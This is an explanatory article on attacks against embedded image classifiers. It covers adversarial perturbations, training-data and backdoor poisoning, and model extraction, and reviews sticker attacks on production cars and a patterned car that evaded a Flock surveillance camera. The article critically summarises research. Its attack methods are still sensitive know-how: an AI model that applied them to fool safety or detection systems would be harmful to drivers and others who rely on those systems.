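# Data poisoning, input perturbation and model extraction in embedded machine-learning classifiers

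## How a classifier on a device can be attacked

A classifier is a program that has learned from examples to assign an input to one of several categories. It might label a photograph "stop sign" or "speed limit", or a minute of vibration readings "normal" or "worn bearing". Many classifiers now run on embedded systems, the computers inside cars, cameras, phones and factory sensors. These computers usually have little memory and power, and outsiders can often physically reach them. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make classifiers fail or copy them against the owner's will, and of how to defend against such attacks.

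Attacks on classifiers predate the current generation of neural networks. In 2004 researchers showed that small edits to a message could get it past the simple learned spam filters of the day. A first attack on training data followed in 2006, against software that wrote detection rules for computer worms. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes both attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). In 2013 two groups independently found a systematic way to compute small edits that make neural networks misclassify inputs, and one of them named the altered inputs adversarial examples, the term still used today.

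### From training data to action

The maker of a car camera that recognizes road signs, for example, collects thousands of photographs and has people label them. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. An outsider can interfere by adding altered photographs to a public collection that the maker uses, by labeling photographs wrongly, or by publishing a ready-made model that the maker adopts as a starting point.

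The trained model is often too large for the product, so the maker compresses it. A standard method is quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Vassilev and colleagues give the typical case as 8-bit integers in place of 32-bit floating-point numbers, which shrinks a model with 500,000 weights from 2 megabytes to half a megabyte. This can decide whether the model fits on the device. One of the boards listed in *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of machine learning on microcontrollers, has 1 megabyte of storage and 340 kilobytes of working memory. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of at most 256 permitted values, so a score that was close to a dividing line may end up on the other side of it. Researchers have built models with hidden behavior that appears only after this rounding.

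The model is then installed on the device, either at the factory or later through an update. An attacker who can tamper with the update can replace the model, and one who can read the device's memory can copy it.

In use, the sensor turns light into numbers, and a preprocessing step crops, resizes and scales them. The model computes a score for each category. Decision logic, which is handwritten code, turns the scores into a decision, perhaps after several frames in a row show the same sign. The car then displays a speed limit or brakes. An outsider without access to the electronics can still change the scene in front of the lens. Someone with the device on a workbench can also feed in numbers behind the sensor or measure side channels, which are physical signals from a working chip, such as its power use or electromagnetic emission, that reveal what it computes.

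Some products use on-device learning, which means the model keeps training after installation. Anyone who can influence what the sensor picks up can therefore also influence what the model learns.

### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on classifiers by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. They distinguish three goals: making the system useless (an availability breakdown), making it give wrong answers (an integrity violation) and learning something confidential (a privacy compromise). In this field, privacy compromises also include learning the secrets of the model itself.

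In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model and leaves the model itself alone. The change, made digitally or in the physical scene, is called a perturbation, and an input perturbed so that the model misclassifies it is called an adversarial example. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the answer the attacker chose. The reported success rate therefore depends on which definition is used. If a model misreads 80 of 100 altered signs, and reads 30 of them as the sign the attacker wanted, the success rate is 80% under the untargeted definition and 30% under the targeted one.

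Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone manipulates the data from which the model learns so that the trained model errs. It comes in three main forms:

- Availability poisoning degrades the model across the board. The maker can usually detect it, because accuracy on ordinary test data drops.
- Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. Vassilev and colleagues call it notoriously hard to defend against.
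- Backdoor poisoning plants hidden behavior that stays out of sight until a particular condition, the trigger, is met.

The first backdoor attack of this kind, BadNets, dates from 2017. The attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen category, so the classifier learns to connect the patch with that category. A backdoor attacker therefore has to manipulate both the training data and the input at the time of use, and no other type of attack in the NIST taxonomy requires both. Ordinary testing is a poor way to detect a backdoor because a model's clean accuracy, the share of unmanipulated inputs that it classifies correctly, can be the same with the backdoor as without.

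Model extraction means obtaining a copy of a model, or part of its design, without the owner's permission. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives, theft and reconnaissance. Thieves want to use the model without paying for its development. Other attackers want a copy they can examine because it makes further attacks easier to prepare.

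That second motive depends on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers the model returns. Gray-box attacks lie in between, where the attacker may, for example, know the architecture but none of the weights. White-box attacks make generous assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and researchers use them mainly to find out how badly a system can fail. Black-box attacks are more realistic, and recent methods for making adversarial examples from a model's answers alone typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

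An attacker can also avoid querying the target by making adversarial examples for a surrogate, a substitute model that the attacker can inspect. These examples often fool the target too, an effect known as transfer. How often they do depends on both models. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports transfer in both directions between an ordinary network and a hardened one. Examples made on the ordinary network produced an error rate of 19.6% on the hardened one, while examples made on the hardened network produced 40.9% on the ordinary one.

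### Why many small changes add up

The simplest classifier computes a linear score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the products. It outputs "stop sign" if the total is above zero and "something else" if it is below. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each the brightness of one pixel, and some weights are +0.02 while the rest are −0.02. Suppose also that a photograph scores +0.4.

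To lower the score, an attacker can reduce every input that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raise every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so a thousand of them lower it by 1.0, from +0.4 to −0.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, because some raise the score and others lower it. Their typical total is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03, so moving the score from +0.4 to below zero by chance would take a deviation about thirteen times the typical one.

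For n inputs with weights of average size m, changing each input by ε produces a worst-case shift of ε × m × n, while the shift from random changes grows only with the square root of n. The gap therefore widens as the number of inputs increases. A small color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so the worst direction is almost 400 times as effective as a random one.

Goodfellow and colleagues put forward this explanation in 2014, against the then common view that adversarial examples came from the extreme non-linearity of neural networks. They first tested it on a linear model, for which it holds exactly. The model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in the worst direction for the model. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

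A neural network is a stack of layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear step. The most common such step, ReLU, passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. The whole network therefore follows one linear formula until a change in the input switches a unit between these two states. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers choose such nearly linear parts because they are easy to train, and that these parts also make the network vulnerable. An attacker uses the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient lists how strongly the error responds to each input at the given point, and anyone with white-box access can compute it. On handwritten digits, one step along the signs of the gradient made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

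"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that including adversarial examples in the training reduced the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

Researchers dispute how much of the behavior of real networks the linear account explains. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) supports the account with a proof that a step along the gradient produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights. The account fits trained networks less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise directly by locating the points where a network's linear formula changes between an image and its adversarial counterpart. The two images lay in different linear regions, and the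 formula changed more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one, the opposite of what the theory suggests. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports a further objection from Tanay and Griffin, who showed that one can build linear models that are not sensitive to adversarial examples. Many inputs and a linear score are dangerous only when the margin is also thin. If the photograph in the worked example had scored +4 instead of +0.4, the same perturbation would have lowered the score only to +3, leaving the classification unchanged.

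Other explanations of adversarial examples focus on what networks learn. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that models rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the category in ordinary data but do not survive a small perturbation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes at least part of the problem to networks representing more features than they have neurons, which makes the features interfere with one another. These explanations can be compatible with linearity. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), linearity makes gradient-based attacks possible, and the interference determines which directions are sensitive. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes another cause, the high dimensionality of a network's "perceptual manifolds",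 roughly the sets of inputs that it assigns to one concept. In August 2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* still described the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

Because the cause is still disputed, device makers have no defense that removes it, only defenses that have held up so far. The arithmetic also gives them a reason to distrust the common reassurance that a product copes well with random sensor noise, since such a product may still fail against a much smaller change in the wrong direction.

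### What a model's answers give away

A linear score is so simple that it is easy to copy, as well as easy to shift by perturbing the input. Suppose a model computes 2a − 3b + 1 from two inputs, a and b. An outsider who knows the form of the formula but none of its numbers can find them all with three queries. The input (0,0) returns 1, which is the constant. The input (1,0) returns 3, so the coefficient of a is 3 − 1 = 2. The input (0,1) returns −2, so the coefficient of b is −2 − 1 = −3. For a linear score with 1,000 inputs, the same method takes 1,001 queries.

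If the device returns only a label, "positive" or "negative", the same three inputs yield positive, positive and negative. The formula a − 2b + 1 fits those labels as well as the original, 2a − 3b + 1, although the two disagree at (0, 0.4). More queries near the dividing line would narrow the range of possible formulas, but they could never distinguish 2a − 3b + 1 from 4a − 6b + 2, which gives the same label for every input.

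Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot obtain an exact copy of a neural network from its answers alone, because many different networks behave identically. For example, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out, or reordering the units in a layer, changes no answers. At best, the attacker can obtain a functionally equivalent model, one that returns the same answer to every possible input. Even this can be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks that give a non-zero answer only in a tiny part of the input space, which an attacker has to search for. Extracting such a network with 30 units in its hidden layer and 8-bit inputs can require on the order of 256 to the 10th power queries, a number with 25 digits. This is a deliberately constructed worst case and is little guide to the average product. They also proved that testing whether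 two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected, even for someone who holds the weights of both. Vassilev and colleagues report this as a result about extraction itself, but the theorem covers only the equivalence test.

Practical attacks have still advanced. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of two-layer networks from high-precision numerical outputs. Other attacks, based on codebreaking methods, work on networks that return only labels. They find the inputs at which single units switch on or off and use these to reconstruct the weights layer by layer. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that a single unit that rarely switches can halt such an attack, and that in deeper networks the number of queries needed to observe a switch can grow exponentially.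 They also proposed a solution. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the same three researchers copied trained networks from their labels alone, with over 98% agreement between copy and original. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) includes black-box tests on a small convolutional network, a type common in image recognition.

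The networks that Ito and colleagues copied were tiny, with 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 units each. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, that they can submit any numbers as input, and that the model calculates with high precision. A quantized model that receives its input through a camera violates at least the last two assumptions. The more serious threat to devices is an attacker who can read the model file or measure the chip's emissions while it computes, because the proofs that extraction is difficult apply only to attackers who are limited to submitting inputs and seeing the answers.

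The 98% figure measures fidelity, the share of inputs on which a copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Accuracy is the share on which a model gives the correct answer. A copy can be as accurate as the original and still give different answers. For example, if an original and a copy each err on 10 of 100 inputs, both are 90% accurate. If no input is misclassified by both, they disagree on 20 inputs and fidelity is 80%. If they err on the same 10 inputs and the task has two categories, fidelity is 100%, because they give the same wrong answers.

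A thief who wants a working product needs only an accurate copy, but an attacker preparing adversarial examples needs a high-fidelity one, because more of the examples then transfer to the original. High fidelity is hard to reach by training a copy on the original's answers. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which even an attacker with the complete training data and all the training settings reached at most 93.4% fidelity, because the training of both models is partly random. Fidelity also depends on the inputs used for the comparison. Ito and colleagues measured it on 100,000 inputs of random numbers, which is a fair test of whether the weights are right but doesn't directly measure agreement on pictures of digits.

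### What is different about devices

Nearly everything so far also applies to a classifier on a server, but an attacker who can buy the device has more access to it. An online service can count and limit queries and block suspicious customers, whereas the owner of a device can query it for as long as it has power, with nobody monitoring them. The owner can also open it, connect to its memory and take measurements from its chip. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) gives the attacker's physical proximity as a reason for the higher risk of side-channel attacks on such hardware, and adds that compact models may themselves be easier to extract.

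If every unit of a product carries the same model, an attacker can buy one, study it at leisure and use the result against all the others, without needing the attack to transfer between different models. Repairs are slower than for an online service, whose operator replaces a model in one place, because the maker of a sensor has to update every unit sold, including those that seldom or never connect to a network. The update channel is itself a risk. On an industry severity scale that runs up to 10, Huckelberry and colleagues rate tampering with model updates at 7.5. They rate adversarial examples, backdoors and model extraction on microcontrollers at 4.2 each, partly because they assume an attacker with physical access.

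Limited computing power restricts the defenses a device can use. One surveyed board runs at 120 megahertz with 640 kilobytes of memory, compared with 3.2 gigahertz and 8 gigabytes in a 2024 smartphone. Even standard encryption of network traffic can be too demanding for devices of this class. Randomized smoothing, one of the defenses against evasion that Vassilev and colleagues consider resilient, runs the model on many noisy versions of each input and takes the most frequent answer. Training on adversarial examples suits small devices better because the maker does most of the extra computation before installation, although it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. It is unsettled whether compressing a model makes it easier to attack. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the loss of precision amplifies errors and weakens a model against attack. Huckelberry and colleagues report that quantized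 models are about as robust as the originals, but also that little is known about the effects of compression.

Finally, a classifier in a product is part of a larger system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of the field, treats robustness as a property of a model and safety as a property of the system around it. A system can be safer or less safe than its model's robustness suggests. Suppose an altered sign fools a classifier in 30% of frames, and the car reacts only when five frames in a row agree. If the errors were independent, the chance of any given five frames all being wrong would be 0.3 to the fifth power, about a quarter of one percent, and the system would filter out nearly all the errors. But the sign, camera and lighting change little between frames, so errors tend to come in runs, and the protection is weaker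 than this calculation suggests. A controller that brakes hard on a single detection would instead turn one wrong frame into an emergency stop. An attack success rate measured on a model alone therefore doesn't establish how the product will behave, which is why researchers have also tested their patterns on production cars.

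## Printed patterns against commercial car and roadside cameras

The best-known physical adversarial examples are stickers on stop signs. In 2018 Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used printed patterns to make an object detector miss a stop sign. An object detector is a classifier that also marks where each object is in a picture. The attack was white-box because the researchers knew the internals of the detector, a public model named YOLO v2. The experiment included no commercial car system, although technology magazines had been running headlines about stickers and self-driving cars since 2017.

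Carmakers don't publish their models, so someone attacking a real car would have to make the pattern on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the car's model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six studies from 2017 to 2024 that hid or faked traffic signs with printed patterns. Four tested no commercial system, one tested a single unnamed vehicle, and one tested a single Tesla model. Wang and colleagues therefore tried three of the published attacks on four production cars.

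### Four cars on a parking roof

Wang and colleagues tested the cars with hiding attacks, in which the attacker tries to stop a car from reporting a real sign. They chose these over appearing attacks, in which the attacker tries to make a car report a sign that isn't there, because hiding disables sign recognition most directly.

Wang and colleagues selected the three attacks that had already hidden signs in the physical world and transferred from one model to another: Eykholt and colleagues (2018), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), and Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022). None of the groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. They then tested each rebuilt attack on the same surrogate model and at the same distances as in the original paper. The rebuilt attacks reached 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with published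 rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Poor reconstruction is therefore unlikely to explain the failure on the cars, but the check provides little evidence about transfer because it covers only the models for which the patterns were made.

Each attack needs a surrogate model, and the group used two public ones, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. YOLO v5 finds and labels objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the picture and then labels them. Combining the attacks with both surrogates and two kinds of sign, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, produced twelve printed patterns.

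The researchers borrowed or rented the four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models. To protect the manufacturers, they referred to the cars only as C1 to C4 and published a list of five models, four of which they had tested. The cars differ in the signs they recognize. C1 displays only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both, which gives five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tested each pair with three attacks and two surrogates, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times, for 90 drives in all.

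An attack counted as successful on a drive if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. A stop sign had to appear before the car passed it. A speed limit had to appear as the car passed the sign, because these cars show a new limit only when they enter the stretch of road where it applies. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs on every drive.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded on all three drives, and the other 28 failed on all three. Both successful combinations worked against C2's stop-sign function. One used the 2018 attack with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, and the other used the 2019 attack with YOLO v5. When the researchers swapped the surrogates, both attacks failed on C2. None of the patterns hid the speed limit sign from C2, and none affected the other three cars.

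The overall success rate was 2 in 30, or 6.67%. The original papers reported transfer rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, an average of 51.6%. The 2022 attack, which had the highest published rate, failed on every car, even though its original paper reported success against a commercial vehicle. The two attacks that worked on C2 had published rates below 50%, so the published rates did not predict which attack would work on a real car.

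The two averages also measure different things. The original papers reported the share of video frames in which a public model missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues reported the share of drives on which a commercial car failed to display it. Part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% may therefore come from the change of measure rather than from more robust models in the cars.

The successes on C2 show that a commercial system can be easier to fool than a public model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maker may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, which would make it more likely to ignore a doubtful sign, or that the car may carry an older model because new designs take years to reach production. They could not test either explanation from outside the car.

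### How far the result reaches

All the drives took place on the roof of a parking structure at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm. The researchers kept the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, and did not test rain, dusk, headlights or ordinary driving speeds. One advantage of the rooftop was that no digital map could contain the newly placed signs, so the cars must have relied on their cameras.

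Three drives per combination are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. An attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failed combinations could have a moderate success rate. The "100%" for the two successful combinations is a rough estimate for the same reason. Wang and colleagues defend the small number, saying that earlier tests on commercial cars had tried each attack only once and that 30 drives per combination would take so long that the sunlight would change. Together, the failures are stronger evidence, because a generally effective attack is unlikely to have failed on all 84 drives.

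Their estimate of coverage is weaker. They write that the results generalize to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, a figure they reached by adding up all the sales of the five brands on their list. The sum includes a brand they did not test and assumes that one model represents everything its brand sells. The attacks did not carry over from C2 to the other three cars, or even from one sign to another on C2, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

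The tests also covered only the display, not braking or steering. If the stop-sign symbol is missing, the driver loses a reminder but can still see the sign. The consequences are more serious in cars that act on recognized signs automatically.

### Signs that stay in memory

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that some cars retain a detected sign after it is gone, which earlier research on these attacks had not taken into account. They showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, and drove the car past the empty spot 20, 40 or 60 seconds later. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. The two cars that read only speed limits, for example, displayed the limit as they passed the spot. The detections lasted longer than in ordinary object tracking, which carries a detection from one frame to the next, typically for less than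 three seconds.

The researchers named this feature spatial memorization. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position, and it deletes the entry only when the car has passed that position, however long this takes. The design suits the task, since a driver still has to obey a stop sign when a truck blocks the view of it.

Memorization changes what an attacker has to achieve. A car approaching a sign has many chances to detect it. To hide the sign, the attack must succeed at every one of them, because a single detection puts the sign into memory. To fake a sign, the attack needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are m such moments, and the attack succeeds at the first with probability p₁, at the second with p₂, and so on. If the moments are independent of one another, the probabilities for the whole approach are:

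- Hiding a real sign: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ
- Creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

If a hiding attack must work at all ten moments of an approach and has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it succeeds with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An appearing attack that needs to work only once, with an independent 10% chance at each moment, succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The appearing attack is therefore almost twice as likely to succeed over the whole approach, even though its success rate in a frame-by-frame test is one-ninth as high.

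An average over frames can therefore mislead badly. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that always works in one half of the approach and never in the other, for an average of 50%. It always fails as a hiding attack, because the car detects the sign in the half where the attack does not work, but it always succeeds as an appearing attack. For five moments with a 50% chance at each, the formulas give a success rate of about 3% for hiding a sign and 97% for making a false one appear.

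The independence assumption is questionable because errors in successive frames tend to come in runs. If the moments were perfectly dependent, an attack would succeed at all of them or at none, and the success rates in the example would stay at 90% for the hiding attack and 10% for the false sign. Real rates should lie between these figures and those of the independent case, which gives a range of 35% to 90% for the hiding attack and 10% to 65% for the false sign.

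The car tests suggest either that an attack's success at one moment is strongly linked to its success at others, or that the attacks are nearly perfect. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 meters. If it can store a sign within one second, it has at least 13 chances to do so on each drive. If those moments were independent, a hiding attack would have to work about 98% of the time at each one to have an even chance of succeeding on three drives in a row. Two combinations of print and car succeeded on all three drives, and no combination had mixed results. This pattern suggests that the outcome depends largely on the pairing of print and car, and little on chance from one moment to the next.

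### Recalculating earlier claims

Few laboratories can afford a fleet of cars, so Wang and colleagues turned the two formulas into metrics that researchers can calculate from tests on public models. They divide the approach into n stretches of equal length and measure the attack's success rate in each, f₁ to fₙ. The number of detection moments is m = d / (v × t), where d is the distance at which the model first detects an unaltered sign, v is the speed of the car and t is the shortest time the system needs to memorize a sign. Each stretch contains m/n moments, so its rate enters the product that many times:

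- System-level hiding success = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)
- System-level appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

They then reprinted the patterns, measured them outdoors on stop signs at distances of up to 30 meters, and calculated both the usual average over frames and the new metric. They tested each attack against the model its inventors had designed it for in the white-box tests, and against six other public models in the transfer tests.

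| Hiding attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, system level | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, system level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail if it performs poorly over just one range of distances. In the white-box test, the 2018 attack worked almost perfectly beyond 20 meters but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 meters, and the 2022 attack fell to 3.1% between 15 and 20 meters. The 2019 attack never dropped below 56.6% and had a system-level success rate of 45.1%. The conclusion that earlier attacks may not be effective at the system level, even with full knowledge of the model, therefore fits the 2018 and 2022 attacks much better than the 2019 attack.

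Two of the attacks score higher at the system level in transfer than in the white-box setting, even though the attacker knows less in transfer. A likely explanation is the averaging over six models. If a pattern fools one model at every distance and the others at only a few distances, that one model can account for most of the average. There is a similar split between C2 and the other three cars.

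Even without the new metric, the frame averages differ widely from the published transfer rates. The 2022 attack fell from a published 89.8% to 35.7% against these six public models, while the 2018 attack rose from 18.9% to 42.6%. These rates evidently depend heavily on the choice of models and the measurement conditions, so some of the weaker-than-expected results on the cars can be explained without reference to the cars' own systems.

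The recalculation reverses the ranking of the hiding and appearing attacks that Zhao and colleagues proposed. In the white-box setting, hiding was about three times as successful as appearing when measured by frames, but at the system level the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. In transfer, the rates were 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding. Zhao and colleagues had also introduced a refinement to make appearing attacks work over a wider range of distances. It raised the frame average by about 22%, but raised the system-level rate only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already succeeded almost every time.

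These system-level rates are calculations, and they depend on t, the minimum time a car needs to store a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parked-car experiment showed that one second is enough, but t could be much shorter. A car at 30 mph covers 30 meters in 2.2 seconds. If t is one second, the car has about two chances to store the sign, and an attack that works 90% of the time at each chance succeeds in 79% of approaches. If t is a twentieth of a second, the time between frames in a common camera, the car has about 45 chances and the success rate falls below 1%. Wang and colleagues averaged over this range of t and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The averages are a reasonable summary, but the real rate for any particular car could be far from them.

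Speed also affects the car tests. By the same formula, with t at one second, the attack that succeeds in 79% of approaches at 30 mph succeeds in only about 24% at 5 mph, because a slow car has many more chances to detect the sign. The tests were run at 5 mph for safety, which may have made the sign harder to hide than it would be in traffic. The calculated transfer rate averages 12.6%, and the measured rate is 6.67%. Wang and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that memorization is a major reason for the failures, but the agreement is less persuasive because the calculation assumes normal road speeds and the measurement was made at 5 mph.

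The results from the four cars don't fit that explanation either. C1 showed no memorization, so memorization could not have made a hiding attack on it harder, yet all six combinations failed. C2 does memorize signs, and it was the only car that the attacks fooled. Four cars are too few to prove much either way, but memorization can't be the whole explanation. The patterns may have failed to transfer to the models in C1, C3 and C4. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to see what the model detects in each frame, but the cars show only the final result.

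Memorization works as an unplanned defense against hiding attacks, and a deliberate defense could build on it. A filter can defeat a hiding attack by restoring the sign at just one moment of the approach, but it would have to work at every moment to stop a false sign. A second source of information, such as a map of known signs, could help against false signs. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that the system uses anything but the camera.

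The researchers did not test appearing attacks on the four cars, so the prediction that false signs are the greater danger is based on public models and the formula. They also did not test patterns that cause one sign to be detected as another. The result of such an attack would depend on whether a later detection replaces the stored one. If so, the detection made in the last stretch before a speed limit sign would count, rather than the first one. They reported their findings to the makers of all four cars.

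### A patterned Toyota and a Flock camera

A demonstration in August 2026 applied the idea of hiding to a whole car. Flock Safety sells roadside cameras to police departments across the United States. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and the system compares their license plates with police databases. According to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), the cameras also record each car's make, model, color and any alterations. The software has to detect a vehicle in the picture before the system can check the plate or record these details.

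Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, tried to make that first step fail. He and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a printed pattern, leaving the license plate uncovered, and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. According to *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026), the camera recorded the car as usual, but the detection software logged nothing. Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch that the test had proved the pattern effective, but that the wheels were a difficulty.

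TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that Swearingen ran about 31 million tests and defeated all 11 open-source detection programs he tried, including software associated with Flock's readers. Both numbers come from Swearingen, and neither measures how well the wrapped car evades a camera.

The 31 million tests were digital, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). They were steps in an automated search that discarded most of the patterns it tried. The number of tests shows how much effort went into the pattern, but measuring how often the finished product works would take repeated trials of one fixed pattern in front of a real camera.

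Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that a pattern that beats one model often fails against several others, and that the search for a single pattern that works across many models was continuing. The claim about 11 programs therefore doesn't mean that one pattern defeats them all, which is much harder than defeating each with a different pattern. A car can display only one pattern at a time, and its driver doesn't know which model the next camera uses.

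The public demonstration used one car and one camera. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), an article on a car news site, called the result encouraging for the project but still a single test, and noted that Donut Media had not yet released its video. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) said Swearingen's material gave little detail on how and why the patterns work.

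The footage that Donut Media released around the start of September was less favorable. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera's software was more than 90% confident that it was seeing a vehicle when the Yaris had no wrap. The software still detected the car with the pattern on its bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows. This blocks the driver's view, and Carscoops judged the result an interesting but wildly impractical proof of concept.

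This is hard to reconcile with the simpler account from August, in which a car with a patterned body passed unnoticed. Both accounts could be true if the wrap already covered the windows at Def Con, or if the result varied from one pass to the next. Such variation would be unsurprising because, according to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only when its confidence reaches 75%. A pattern that lowers the confidence from just over 90% to near that threshold would succeed on some passes and fail on others, depending on the light and the angle.

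As with hidden traffic signs, the pattern has to work in every frame if one frame above the threshold is enough to trigger the camera. A passing car appears in many frames, so a pattern with a 90% success rate per frame would still leave the car exposed on most passes if the frames were independent. In the stage with the bare bodywork pattern, the effect came and went, as it would in a hiding attack of this kind.

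Carscoops also mentions no control test. Covering the windows adds more of the pattern, but it also hides the glass, which is visible in most pictures of cars. The software may have missed the Yaris because of the special pattern or because the car no longer looked much like a car. Testing a second wrap over the same surfaces, in a plain color or a random design, would distinguish these explanations. The special pattern exploits a weakness in the model only if it does much better than a random one.

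Repeated passes with ordinary cars would also help, because these cameras make mistakes on those too. Jalopnik reports that in Roseville, California, Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time, according to the town. Reading a plate is a different task from detecting a vehicle, but the figure is a reminder that one missed car means little without the normal miss rate. The unwrapped Yaris provided only a limited baseline, from one car in one place.

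The demonstration is also weaker evidence than it seems about transfer from public models to closed products. In *The Camouflage Hoodie*, rawveg (2026) reports that Swearingen had examined the model file that ships on Flock cameras. That would make the test closer to a white-box attack than the car experiments, in which Wang and colleagues knew nothing about the models they were attacking. If the report is right, the partial success tells us little about patterns made on surrogate models. It is better evidence that a model inside a product is only as secret as the product's storage. Even with that advantage, the pattern on the bodywork alone did not keep the car hidden.

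Swearingen has a financial interest in the claims because the project, noRecognition, sells clothing with similar patterns through a crowdfunding campaign. The campaign had a goal of $5,000 and had raised more than $130,000 by August 31, according to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* By September 4 it had raised $194,103 from 1,138 backers, rawveg reports. The Toyota result is not evidence that the clothing works, because detecting a person is a different task from detecting a car, and fabric folds and moves with its wearer.

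People who buy adversarial clothing to avoid surveillance may take risks because they trust it. *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, a 2020 review, found that researchers' public statements about physical attacks suggested a wider use than their tests supported, and warned that people who rely on an unreliable method to evade detection can end up in danger. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* argued that there is no reason to trust the technology without serious testing.

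Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns offline so that camera makers cannot train their models on them. This also makes it difficult, for now, for independent researchers to test the claims about the patterns.

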